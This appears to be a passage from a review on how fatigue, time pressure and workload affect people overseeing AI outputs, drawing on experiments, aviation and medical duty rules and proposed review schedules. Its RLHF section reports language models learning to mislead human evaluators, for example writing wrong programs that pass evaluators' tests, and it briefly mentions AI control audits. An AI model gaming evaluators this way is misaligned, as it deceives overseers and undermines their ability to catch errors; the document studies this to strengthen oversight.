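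The task was also a poor model of oversight. Before seeing the advice, participants were right only 51% to 54% of the time, and they had no evidence to check besides the review itself. Those who rejected wrong advice may have been stubbornly keeping a lucky guess rather than recognizing the error. The accuracy results are hard to use because the paper's table gives identical figures for all three groups, while its text says the group with ChatGPT's explanations was significantly more accurate.

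In the experiment, the threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice. The time limit made them rush, and they used only 20 of their 30 seconds on average. Yet with ChatGPT's explanations, people became worse at resisting wrong advice under both kinds of pressure. Extra thought probably didn't help because people could discover so little by thinking.

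### Deadlines and stakes

People seem to benefit more from extra effort when they can work out the answer. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult GPT-4o, which gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale. In one experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers the AI gave them, while the other participants rejected 20.0%. They were also slightly more likely to follow right answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

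In another experiment, Shaw and Nave limited about half of the 485 participants to 30 seconds per puzzle. The results cover the puzzles on which participants consulted the AI.

| AI's answer | Followed with no limit | Followed with 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The deadline didn't make people follow more wrong answers. It seems to have made them follow fewer right ones, but the two changes did not differ significantly (p = 0.102). Running out of time counted as a wrong answer, which could explain some of the drop.

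The time limit also reduced accuracy by similar amounts on puzzles without AI (13.5 points), when the AI was right (13.5) and when it was wrong (11.3). This resembles what we would expect if time pressure and the AI's help affected accuracy separately. But the AI gave a rationale with every answer, so the experiment can't show whether hurried people would have treated a bare answer differently. Some people who gave the AI's wrong answer might also have reached it themselves, because it was the tempting one.

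In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice lowered accuracy by 17.6 percentage points when there were no stakes, and adding stakes did not significantly change this effect (a difference of only 1.5 points, p = 0.576). Stakes did reduce how much advice raised confidence, from about 46 points to 36 (p = 0.006).

### Models trained on human approval

In all of these experiments, the explanations stayed the same whatever the reader's state. Over a longer period, training could adapt explanations to what readers accept. Many language models learn partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and training adjusts the language model to score well with the reward model.

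In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the outputs of models before and after RLHF. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long story, and could see the story and the model's argument for its answer. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

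| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False acceptance, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model made for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' own accuracy. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). In the checking model, *d*, the chance that a check exposes the error, fell, but *c*, the chance of checking, did not. The reason is fairly clear for the programs. Training rewarded the model for writing programs that passed two simple tests, chosen to imitate the evaluators' habits, and many of these programs passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong.

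The experiment can't show whether time pressure made evaluators easier to mislead, because Wen and colleagues never varied the time limits. The three-minute limit for the stories was tight. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, and someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through 720 in that time.

Part of the result has also failed to replicate. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll blame flaws in the training (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). Their longer account, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, explains that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, so the model usually couldn't have known the answer, and that the reward model didn't see the story at all. When they reran the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

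When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model that reasoned step by step, training did make the answers more accurate. They did this only for the general reward model, and they did not repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment, where the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. They would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the programming result.

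Wen and colleagues replied that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, because people short of time can't check long texts either. If so, they simulated training on the approval of reviewers who never check anything. Real reviewers who open even half the files would penalise some of the false arguments, so the experiment provides little evidence about training on the approval of people who are merely tired.

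### Tired approvals as a training signal

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who supervise AI agents stop paying close attention in the short term and lose the skills they need in the long term. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which a tired overseer approves a plan because its rationale is fluent, and the developer counts the approval as a success. Training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, and these make the next overseer less likely to look closely.

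Evidence supports parts of this loop. Developers train models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users preferred models that agreed with them. But they call the loop "potential" and cite no study that follows all of it, from an overseer's fatigue to the behaviour of a model trained on that person's approvals.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) shows mathematically how a bias of this kind could survive training. Suppose people normally prefer response A to response B half the time, but 20% of ratings come from people in an altered state, who choose A 15 percentage points more often. Overall, A is then preferred 53% of the time (0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53). Random errors average out as ratings accumulate, but this shift does not, because it always favours A.

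A reward model that fits these ratings perfectly would score A higher than B by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Ideal training would multiply the odds of A over B by *e*^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. If A and B were equally likely before training, A would then make up about 77% of the cases where the model gives one or the other.

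These numbers are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say there is no direct evidence of such a shift among people who rate model outputs. They also focus mainly on distress from disturbing material, not tiredness. If sleep loss made some raters more suspicious of fluent answers and haste made others less suspicious, the shifts could partly cancel out.

Tired people may approve more wrong outputs without increasing a model's reward for being persuasive. That reward is the increase in acceptance from adding an explanation to a wrong output. With separate effects, the increase is 8.5 points for either reviewer. It is larger for the impaired reviewer in the second case (10 points against 4) but smaller in the third (2 against 4). Tiredness therefore increases the reward for persuasion only if explanations raise acceptance more among tired reviewers, which is the same interaction that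 experiments have yet to show clearly.

A weaker version of the argument does not depend on it. If both reviewers accept 95% of right outputs, in the first case the rested reviewer is 68 percentage points more likely to accept a right output than an unexplained wrong one, while the impaired reviewer is only 42.5 points more likely. Careless approval therefore reduces the reward for being right, even if it doesn't change the reward for being persuasive.

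A little evidence suggests that labels change as people go on working. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. At first they gave the same label about 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row. In later batches this rose to 1.7 to 1.9 times, and they agreed with each other less. With only three people, these changes could easily reflect differences between the texts. And repeating a label would make the data less informative but would not necessarily favour fluent outputs.

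### Will people adapt, or better tools suffice?

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that authorising actions is harder than judging search results, that reports of mental decline are accumulating, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust.

The first reply gives good reason to expect the work to be difficult, but it doesn't show that people get worse at the work by doing it. The reports are mostly people's own accounts, along with a study that found less connectivity between brain regions in people writing essays with a language model. That study did not measure whether people missed more errors after months of reviewing. Shaw and Nave's participants improved a good deal within seven puzzles when they had money at stake and learned of their mistakes. Overseers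 who never learn of their mistakes have less chance to improve, and may instead adapt by reading less.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but reply that a person still needs attention to use an explanation, that explanations can themselves mislead, and that no interface fully prevents people from tiring of approvals. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) supports the claim that explanations can mislead. Its participants judged AI answers that were right 70% of the time, and were much worse at recognising wrong answers when given supporting text from a language model than when given the source document (a difference of 1.18 standard deviations). But giving reviewers the source document is also a way to improve their tools, so the result counts against only one kind of tool. The study also did not test tired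 people, so it can't show whether good tools would be enough for them.

Mitchell and colleagues also reject the idea that training on human preferences will make oversight unnecessary, because the raters' weaknesses would carry over into the training. They add that developers increasingly use feedback from AI instead of people, which makes human feedback less reliable as a corrective. This shift also weakens their argument, since approvals by tired raters can do less damage if training uses fewer of them.

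### The missing experiment

A proper test of step 3 would have experienced reviewers work whole shifts on past cases with known outcomes, so their mistakes could not harm anyone. Each reviewer would work some shifts rested and others impaired, in random order. Sleep loss, deadlines, competing tasks, long watches and repeated prompts would each need a separate comparison to show which of them caused the result.

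Within each shift, a random half of the outputs would come with the model's explanation. But explanations take time to read, so under a quota they could increase time pressure as well as persuade overseers. Adding a neutral summary of the same length to some outputs would help separate these effects.

The wrong outputs should be the model's own errors, some with flaws that a careful reader could spot in the explanation and others with flaws that only a check of the underlying records would reveal. Reaching those records should take one click in some cases and several minutes' work in others, to test the conjecture that tired people compensate only when checking is easy. Reviewers' decisions and logs of which records they opened would give estimates of *c*, *d* and *a* for each condition.

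The researchers would also have to decide in advance how to measure an interaction. Suppose an explanation raises false acceptance from 10% to 20% in rested reviewers and from 40% to 50% in tired ones. The increase is 10 points in both groups, so there is no interaction in percentage points. But the odds of acceptance rise 2.25-fold in the rested group and only 1.5-fold in the tired one, so researchers using logistic regression, which works with odds, could conclude that explanations matter less to tired people. Percentage points are the better measure for an organisation that wants to know how many more errors will get through.

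Cost may be the main reason nobody has done this. Detecting the 6-point interaction in the second case would take around 1,900 independent judgements of wrong outputs in each of the four conditions, or 7,600 in all. If 5% of outputs were wrong, reviewers would have to check 152,000 outputs, or about 317 shifts' work at 480 per shift. Raising the share of wrong outputs to 25% would cut this to about 63 shifts, but reviewers would then probably miss a smaller share of the wrong outputs than they do at work, because of the low-prevalence effect.

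## Hours, breaks and rotation

No one seems to have run a trial of working schedules for people who review AI explanations, so an organisation setting such a schedule has to borrow from other fields. Airport security, aviation and medicine have regulated working hours for decades and have tested some of their rules. Most of the tests measured whether a better schedule helped people miss less or make fewer mistakes, not whether it helped them resist wrong advice.

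### Limits on continuous review

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), airport screeners should normally review X-ray images of luggage for no more than 20 minutes at a time, followed by at least 10 minutes without images. The limit applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. Screeners may spend the 10 minutes on other work, such as searching bags by hand, rather than resting.

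The limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023). *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) tested it on 71 professional screeners, who searched simulated luggage for guns, knives and bombs for an hour. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Everyone did the test twice, once with threats in one-eighth of the bags and once with threats in half.

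Neither group became worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. Sensitivity rose slightly after the first 20 minutes, perhaps because the screeners had warmed up. Breaks had no effect on detection, but screeners who worked without them reported more distress (p = 0.003).

Threats are much rarer at a real checkpoint, and missing one matters more. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues therefore ran a four-month trial at an international airport (*Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, 2023). They let 22 screeners work for up to an hour in a quiet room away from the checkpoint, while 19 others kept to the usual limit. The airport's software inserted pictures of fictional threats into about 2% of the images and recorded whether screeners found them.

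| Average per screener | Up to 60 minutes | About 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Length of session | 35 min | 21 min |
| Fictional threats found | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags sent for a manual search | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Time per image | 3.6 s | 3.8 s |

None of the differences in performance was significant, though the comparison could have missed a loss of up to about 4 percentage points in detection. Within the long sessions, detection declined over time only when screeners were going through images unusually fast, which they did for about 15% of the images. Meuter and Lacherez had earlier found the same pattern at another airport. On average, the screeners thought the best session length was about 32 minutes and found it hard to continue after about 39. Buser and colleagues suggest a limit of 30 to 40 minutes if trials elsewhere give similar results.

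These screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and the software told them about each fictional threat. Most AI reviewers get no such feedback, and many can't choose when to stop. In the trial, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time on task, workload, date and time of day combined, so the choice of reviewer may matter more than the length of the session.

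### Breaks and rotation

Mackworth's half-hour break helped his observers, but the luggage experiments give little reason to think that the exact timing of breaks matters within the first hour. Buser and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, in which novices screened luggage for an hour with 10-minute breaks, 5-minute breaks or breaks whenever they liked. The three groups performed equally well. The better reason for regular breaks is that screeners reported distress without them, which could affect their work over months even if it doesn't within an hour.

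Breaks leave less time for each file if the quota stays the same. A reviewer with 480 files and an eight-hour shift has 60 seconds per file. Working 20 minutes on and 10 off would cut this to 40 seconds, and working 40 on and 10 off would cut it to 48. Either schedule would reduce a risk that was barely detectable in the airport trial, but would add time pressure, which raised overreliance in the alien-medicine experiment.

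Rotation loses less working time than a break because the reviewer does other useful work. But none of these experiments separated the benefit of different work from the benefit of stopping, so the case for rotation rests mainly on the theory that monotony is the problem. If that theory is right, the second task should be a different kind of work. A reviewer who moves from explanations about pupils to explanations about welfare claims is still reading a model's text and pressing "accept" or "reject". Rotation is also unlikely to reverse habituation that has built up over weeks, and every switch takes time. At airports with remote screening rooms, for instance, screeners lose time walking to and from the checkpoint.

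### Duty hours, nights and rest in aviation

Session limits can't help a reviewer who arrives at work short of sleep. Limits on duty hours and minimum rest periods give people time to sleep, ideally at night.

Airline pilots have some of the most detailed rules. In both the United States and the European Union, the longest permitted flight duty period depends on when the pilot starts and how many flights the duty includes. The period runs from reporting for duty until the aircraft has parked after the last flight. The limits below, in hours, are for crews without extra pilots to relieve them. The US limits come from *Table B to Part 117* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The European limits come from Transport Malta's *FTL Checklist* (2025), which reproduces the European rules.

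| Start of duty | US, one flight | EU, one flight | US, six flights | EU, six flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 a.m. | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 p.m. | 12 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| 11 p.m. | 10 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 a.m. | 9 | 11 | 9 | 9 |

The US limits are looser by day and tighter at night than the European ones. European airlines can also extend the basic limits by up to an hour twice in seven days, but not for duties that start between 7 p.m. and 6.14 a.m. Pilots have the same physiology in both places, so the exact numbers must reflect judgement and negotiation as well as research on sleep. An organisation that borrows these limits is adopting the principle that night shifts should be shorter than day shifts, but the numbers themselves are not tested thresholds.

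Both systems also require rest between duties. ALPA's *14 CFR 117.25* gives the US minimum as 10 hours, including an opportunity for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep. European pilots must have at least 12 hours at their home base or 10 elsewhere, or the length of the duty they have just finished if that is longer. The European guidance divides the 10 hours into eight for sleep, one for washing and eating, and half an hour of travel each way. A reviewer with an hour's commute each way would need 11 hours off to have the same opportunity to sleep.

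Aviation rules treat 2 a.m. to 5.59 a.m. as the low point of the body clock. US airlines may schedule no more than three consecutive duties that overlap with those hours, or five if each includes at least two hours' rest in suitable accommodation, according to the regulation's text on CustomsMobile. In Europe, pilots on consecutive night duties may make no more than four flights per duty, and airlines must actively manage the resulting fatigue.

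In April 2024, after a panel of sleep scientists had reported on fatigue among US air traffic controllers, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered at least 10 hours off before any shift and 12 before a midnight shift (FAA, 2024). The previous minimum between shifts was nine hours, according to AVweb's *FAA Announces Revised Air Traffic Controller Rest Guidelines*. The controllers' union opposed introducing the rules immediately because it feared staff shortages and more overtime, which could have cancelled out the benefit of the extra rest. The two sides then agreed on a version that also gave controllers 12 hours off after a midnight shift, the FAA announced.

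The required rest before a midnight shift has since fallen to 10 hours. The FAA told Flying (*FAA Modifies Rest Rules for Air Traffic Controllers*) that the change would match schedules more closely to traffic and give more flexibility on busy evenings. Controllers must still have 12 hours of rest after a midnight shift. The FAA's *GENOT N JO 7210.966 Basic Watch Schedule* (2025), which added this requirement to the controllers' scheduling rules, expires on 31 December 2026.

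### Adjusting rosters to measured fatigue

Fixed limits treat everyone who starts at the same hour alike, even if one slept well and another badly. A fatigue risk management system uses evidence of actual fatigue to change the roster. Under eCFR's *§ 117.7 Fatigue risk management system*, US airlines can exceed the standard limits if the FAA finds such a system at least as safe and approves it. The system must include a policy, training, a way for crew to report fatigue, fatigue monitoring, incident reporting and a performance evaluation.

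The European rules describe three ways for airlines to identify fatigue: predicting it from the roster, looking for it during normal operations through surveys and performance data, and investigating its part in incidents afterwards. The rules also require an airline to change the schedule or the crew arrangements if duties on that schedule run over the maximum on more than 33% of occasions in a season. An AI review team could easily adapt this rule by changing its schedule or staffing when too many shifts end with unfinished files.

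EASA's *Fatigue Risk Management*, a guide by the EU's aviation safety agency, warns that limits are not enough and that crew must be able to report fatigue without fear of the consequences. Reports can still mislead, since neither the sonar searchers' sleepiness nor the medical students' sense of effort predicted their performance well. A review team that copied this system would therefore also need to measure false acceptance directly, although that is harder than collecting reports of tiredness.

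### Naps

Rosekind, Graeber and colleagues (1994), in *Crew Factors in Flight Operations IX*, tested planned naps for NASA on long flights across the Pacific. Twelve crew members took turns resting in their seats for 40 minutes during the cruise, while nine carried on with their usual duties. The rest group fell asleep in 93% of their rest periods, usually within six minutes, and slept for about 26 minutes.

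In the last 90 minutes of flight, recordings of brain waves and eye movements picked up 34 brief episodes of sleepiness among the 12 crew members who had napped and 120 among the nine who had not, or about three per person compared with 13. During descent and landing, the first group had none and the second had 22. Those who had napped also did better on a test of reaction time. The study was small and measured alertness, not how people handled a machine's advice.

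Naps seem to help on the ground as well. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Effects of Napping on ATC Night-shift Performance* (2000), controllers who napped for 45 minutes or two hours during a simulated night shift were more vigilant afterwards, but had moderate difficulty getting up. *Alertness management* warns that naps can cause grogginess on waking, called sleep inertia, and may affect later sleep. A reviewer who resumes work straight after a nap might do worse than one who had not napped.

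Regulators disagree about whether the benefit of naps in the pilot's seat is worth the risk. According to Flight Safety Foundation, some foreign airlines allow them but the FAA does not. Hilditch et al. (2020) found that pilots at one long-haul airline that allowed these naps took them on 46% of 239 flights.

### Shorter shifts for doctors

Hospitals have compared whole schedules in randomised trials, with conflicting results. In *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units*, Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004) assigned first-year doctors either to a traditional schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, or to one with shifts of about 16 hours at most. The doctors made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100 on the shorter one.

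Two much larger trials found no gain for patients from limits on shift length. In *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training* (2016), Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues compared standard limits with flexible rules in 117 surgical training programmes. Both groups kept an average limit of 80 hours a week. Deaths or serious complications occurred in 9.0% of patients under the standard limits and 9.1% under the flexible rules. In *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules* (2019), Silber, Bellini and colleagues made a similar comparison in 63 internal medicine programmes. Within 30 days, 12.2% of patients died under the standard limits and 12.5% under the flexible rules, which met the trial's test for being no worse.

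One reason may be that shorter shifts gave doctors little extra sleep. In the internal medicine trial, first-year doctors slept an average of 7.03 hours a day under the standard limits and 6.85 under the flexible rules, a difference of 11 minutes. Deaths are also an imprecise measure of doctors' mistakes, because colleagues catch many mistakes and many patients would die or recover regardless.

*Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) is the trial with the clearest warning for AI review. In six children's intensive care units, doctors made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days when the hospitals abolished shifts of 24 hours or more, compared with 79 on the old schedule. But each doctor also had an average of 8.8 patients on the new schedule, up from 6.7. When the researchers adjusted for this, the new schedule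 was no longer associated with more errors. This doesn't prove that workload caused the additional errors, but it fits the concern that relieving fatigue without adding staff creates time pressure.

### Handover

Shorter shifts also mean more handovers, and at each one the next person may not learn something important. A day split into two 12-hour shifts has two handovers, while one split into three eight-hour shifts has three. Suppose each handover causes one mistake, and the shorter shifts cut other mistakes from 6 a day to 5.5. The total would still rise from 8 to 8.5. In the surgical trial, 46% of doctors under the standard limits said they had handed over patients with active problems, compared with 32% under the flexible rules.

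Better handovers can recover some of this loss. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) studied nine hospitals that trained doctors to hand over patients in a fixed order, with a written summary, and had the incoming doctor repeat the main points. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and handovers took no longer. The study compared the hospitals before and after the change, so something else may have contributed.

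Handover is easier for a team that reviews separate files than for a hospital, because most files are finished before the shift ends. It matters more when an overseer's shift ends while an AI agent is partway through a long job. The incoming overseer might catch up by reading the agent's own summary and accept another explanation without checking it. To avoid this, the outgoing overseer should record which actions they checked against the actual files or logs and which they did not.

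### Rules for AI overseers

AI law is much less specific about working conditions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must, as appropriate, be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves them free to organise their own resources.

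Neither article limits working hours or caseloads, or requires breaks. Article 14 comes closest to a staffing rule when it requires that two people normally verify a remote biometric identification match separately before anyone acts on it. The text doesn't say whether "necessary support" includes enough time and rest, though one could argue that it does. The EDPS's recommendations on working hours and review time are only advice.

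General employment law fills part of the gap. The EU's Working Time Directive guarantees most workers 11 hours' rest a day and a break when they work more than six hours. It also limits their average week to 48 hours, and limits night workers to an average of eight hours in 24. It would allow the school reviewer's nine-hour shift if the rules on breaks and weekly hours were met, and it does not limit the number of files.

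Knowing about automation bias is probably a weak substitute for limits on overseers' hours, just as knowing about security problems did not seem to make developers more careful with agents' requests. European law requires airlines to train their pilots about fatigue, but it also limits the pilots' hours.

Article 14 does not yet apply to high-risk systems. Its duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including several in education and employment, and the second to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

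### A schedule for one review team

Suppose the school authority has 480 predictions to review each day and wants a schedule that reflects this evidence. In the table, "borrowed" means another field has tested the measure or made it a rule.

| Element | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions of up to 40 minutes, which reviewers can end early | Borrowed | Airport trial |
| Ten minutes away from the queue after each session | Borrowed | X-ray rule; breaks reduced distress but not misses |
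| Other work in those ten minutes, such as phoning schools about missing marks | Guess | Screeners rotate, but no test isolated the benefit |
| Eight sessions a day at most | Guess | Chosen to fit an eight-hour shift |
| An average of two minutes per file | Guess | Depends on how long a check takes |
| No routine review at night | Guess | Files can wait, and the sleep-loss experiments disagree |
| For urgent night cover, three nights in a row at most and 12 hours off after each | Borrowed | US rules for pilots and controllers |
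| A 40-minute nap on night shifts | Borrowed | NASA study |
| No decisions for 20 minutes after waking | Guess | Allows for sleep inertia |
| A structured written handover for unfinished files | Borrowed | Hospital study |
| A list in the handover of the records already checked | Guess | Meant to stop the next reviewer relying on the explanation |
| Fewer files or more staff if over a third of shifts overrun | Borrowed | European rule for airline schedules |

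No element has the status "tested in AI review", because none has been through such a test.

Eight sessions of 40 minutes give each reviewer 320 minutes with the files, enough to review 160 at two minutes each. The eight breaks from the queue and a 30-minute meal take up 110 more minutes, which leaves 50 for handover and difficult cases. The authority would therefore need three reviewers for the 480 files that one person used to handle at a minute each. Most of the extra cost comes from doubling the time per file. If the authority can't pay for three reviewers, it could keep the longer checks and review only some of the files, but it would have to decide which ones.

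None of this will help with cases like the failing pupil unless the reviewers can also open this term's marks.

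## Workload, order of information and planted errors

A team that can't hire more reviewers can review all of its outputs hurriedly or some of them carefully. Suppose eight reviewers have five hours each to review 600 outputs a day, 30 of them wrong. A careful review takes six minutes and has a false acceptance rate of 0.27, which the checking formula gave for a reviewer who checks 80% of outputs. A hurried review takes four minutes and has a rate of 0.525, which the formula gave for a reviewer who checks 50%.

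| Plan | Wrong outputs reviewed | Accepted in review | Released unreviewed | Total errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry through all 600 | 30 | 15.8 | 0 | about 16 |
| Review a random 400 carefully | 20 | 5.4 | 10 | about 15 |
| Review a well-chosen 400 carefully | 27 | 7.3 | 3 | about 10 |
| Review all 600 carefully with 12 reviewers | 30 | 8.1 | 0 | about 8 |

All of these inputs are assumed, and a real team would have to measure its own. With these numbers, hurrying and random selection let through almost the same number of errors because they catch errors at almost the same rate per minute. If a careful review took ten seconds longer, hurrying would be slightly better. Choosing the 400 well brings most of the benefit of hiring four more people, but the choice has to be better than chance. If the 400 contained only 19 of the errors, slightly more errors would pass than if the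 team had hurried.

It also matters how quickly extra checking stops helping. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured this in an AI reviewer, a Claude model that looked for one wrong figure in each AI-written draft. One lookup caught the error in 32% of the faulty drafts, three caught it in 48% and nine caught it in all of them. Nine lookups would therefore catch about three errors if spread over nine faulty drafts, but only one if all were used on the same draft. The test gives no direct evidence about people, and some checks can't usefully be shortened. If it takes four minutes to get the failing pupil's marks from another system, a two-minute check won't find the error.

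### Choosing what people review

The simplest way to choose is to estimate each output's chance of being wrong and start with the riskiest. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that this can waste time on errors that reviewers can't easily put right. A reviewer can correct a wrong figure from a table, but may have to do a lot of work to correct an answer that stretches a finding too far. They propose ranking outputs by the value of reviewing them:

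value = risk × ease of correction × harm ÷ cost of review

The comparison of the two rankings used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims. Half of the answers were deliberately wrong, and only 144 could be reviewed. Nearly all the answers that each ranking selected were wrong, but the risk ranking selected about 43 errors that a fixed rule could correct, while the value ranking selected about 102.

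The value ranking also left more of the serious errors unreviewed. In one run it skipped every answer that overstated its scope, because the researchers had scored such errors as hard to correct. No human reviewers took part, and the researchers chose the scores for harm and ease of correction themselves.

An overseer who only accepts or rejects doesn't have to correct anything, so the ranking should use the chance that a check exposes the error instead of how easy the error is to correct. The failing pupil's file would then rank low while the marks are slow to reach, and much higher once they can be opened with one click.

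The risk estimate should not depend on the model's explanation. A fluent justification might lead the ranking system to rate an output as safe, and then no person would see it. Anthropic kept its agent's statements out of its automatic check for a similar reason. The team should review a few randomly chosen low-ranked outputs every day, because it can't otherwise find out how many errors the ranking misses.

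Even with a perfect ranking, reviewers would not catch every error. AI control, a set of safety methods for models that might act against their users, has a trusted but weaker model choose which outputs people audit. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that these methods assume an audit reveals any successful attack. However, the careful reviewers in the example above would miss more than one error in four.

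### Fatigue-aware deferral

These rankings treat a reviewer as equally good all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, describe a system that doesn't. For each case, it decides whether a person or a model should make the decision, and it takes into account how many cases the person has already handled in that session. If that number is *n*, the person's accuracy is

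*w*₀ + (*w*₁ − *w*₀)(*n*/*p*)² up to case *p*, and

*w*₂ + (*w*₁ − *w*₂) / (1 + *e*^(*k*(*n* − *m*))) after it.

Accuracy starts at *w*₀, rises to a peak of *w*₁ as the person warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve towards a floor of *w*₂. The curve is halfway down at case *m*, and *k* sets how steeply it falls. With one set of the paper's example values and a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches almost 100% after ten cases, and falls to 85% after 75 cases and 72% after 100.

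The system beat four earlier methods on all four image sets tested. Its accuracy on everyday pictures, averaged over every possible division of work between person and model, was 74.0%, compared with 71.0% for the best earlier method. On colon tissue slides, it was 84.1%, compared with 83.2%.

However, Zhang and colleagues simulated both the people and their fatigue. The simulated people made mistakes at the rate the curve predicted, so the results show what such a system could gain if fatigue worked this way. As a check, they also used a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram readers, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. But the much larger study of English breast screening found no significant decline in cancer detection over 200 cases. If people who review AI output are like the English readers, the system would take work away from people who were still doing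 it well.

The simulated people also saw no AI recommendation or explanation, and they didn't recover until the next session, so breaks would have made no difference. For oversight, the bigger problem is that the system lets the model decide alone when the person is tired. If an output can wait, holding it for a rested colleague would be safer.

### Own judgement first

Once the team has chosen an output to review, it can control what the reviewer sees first. Cognitive forcing functions are design features that interrupt quick judgement and make people think before they decide. Doctors used checklists and diagnostic time-outs in this way before *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice.

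The study's 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table shows which ingredient people chose to remove when the AI was wrong.

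| | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | 64% | 48% | |
| Chose correctly | 8% | 27% | 49% |

Forcing lowered false acceptance by 16 points (p = 0.003), but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other. When the researchers also counted the choice of replacement, people followed the AI's wrong answer 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without it, not a significant difference.

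Overall, people chose the right ingredient about equally often with forcing (57%) and without it (56%). Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong, so it must have lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right. Forcing is still worthwhile for an overseer if missed errors do much more harm than needless corrections.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted these designs slightly less, but those differences were not significant. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so reviewers' preferences may be a poor guide for choosing a screen.

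Later tests have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase cognitive load. Participants thought a different prompt, which asked what would happen if a step changed, was more helpful. Combining the two prompts did not help further and may have done harm.

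*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which leave some of the work to the reader, on people who looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more, possibly because a full solution to either task is easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three cognitive forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The review *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that cognitive forcing made automation bias worse in some studies.

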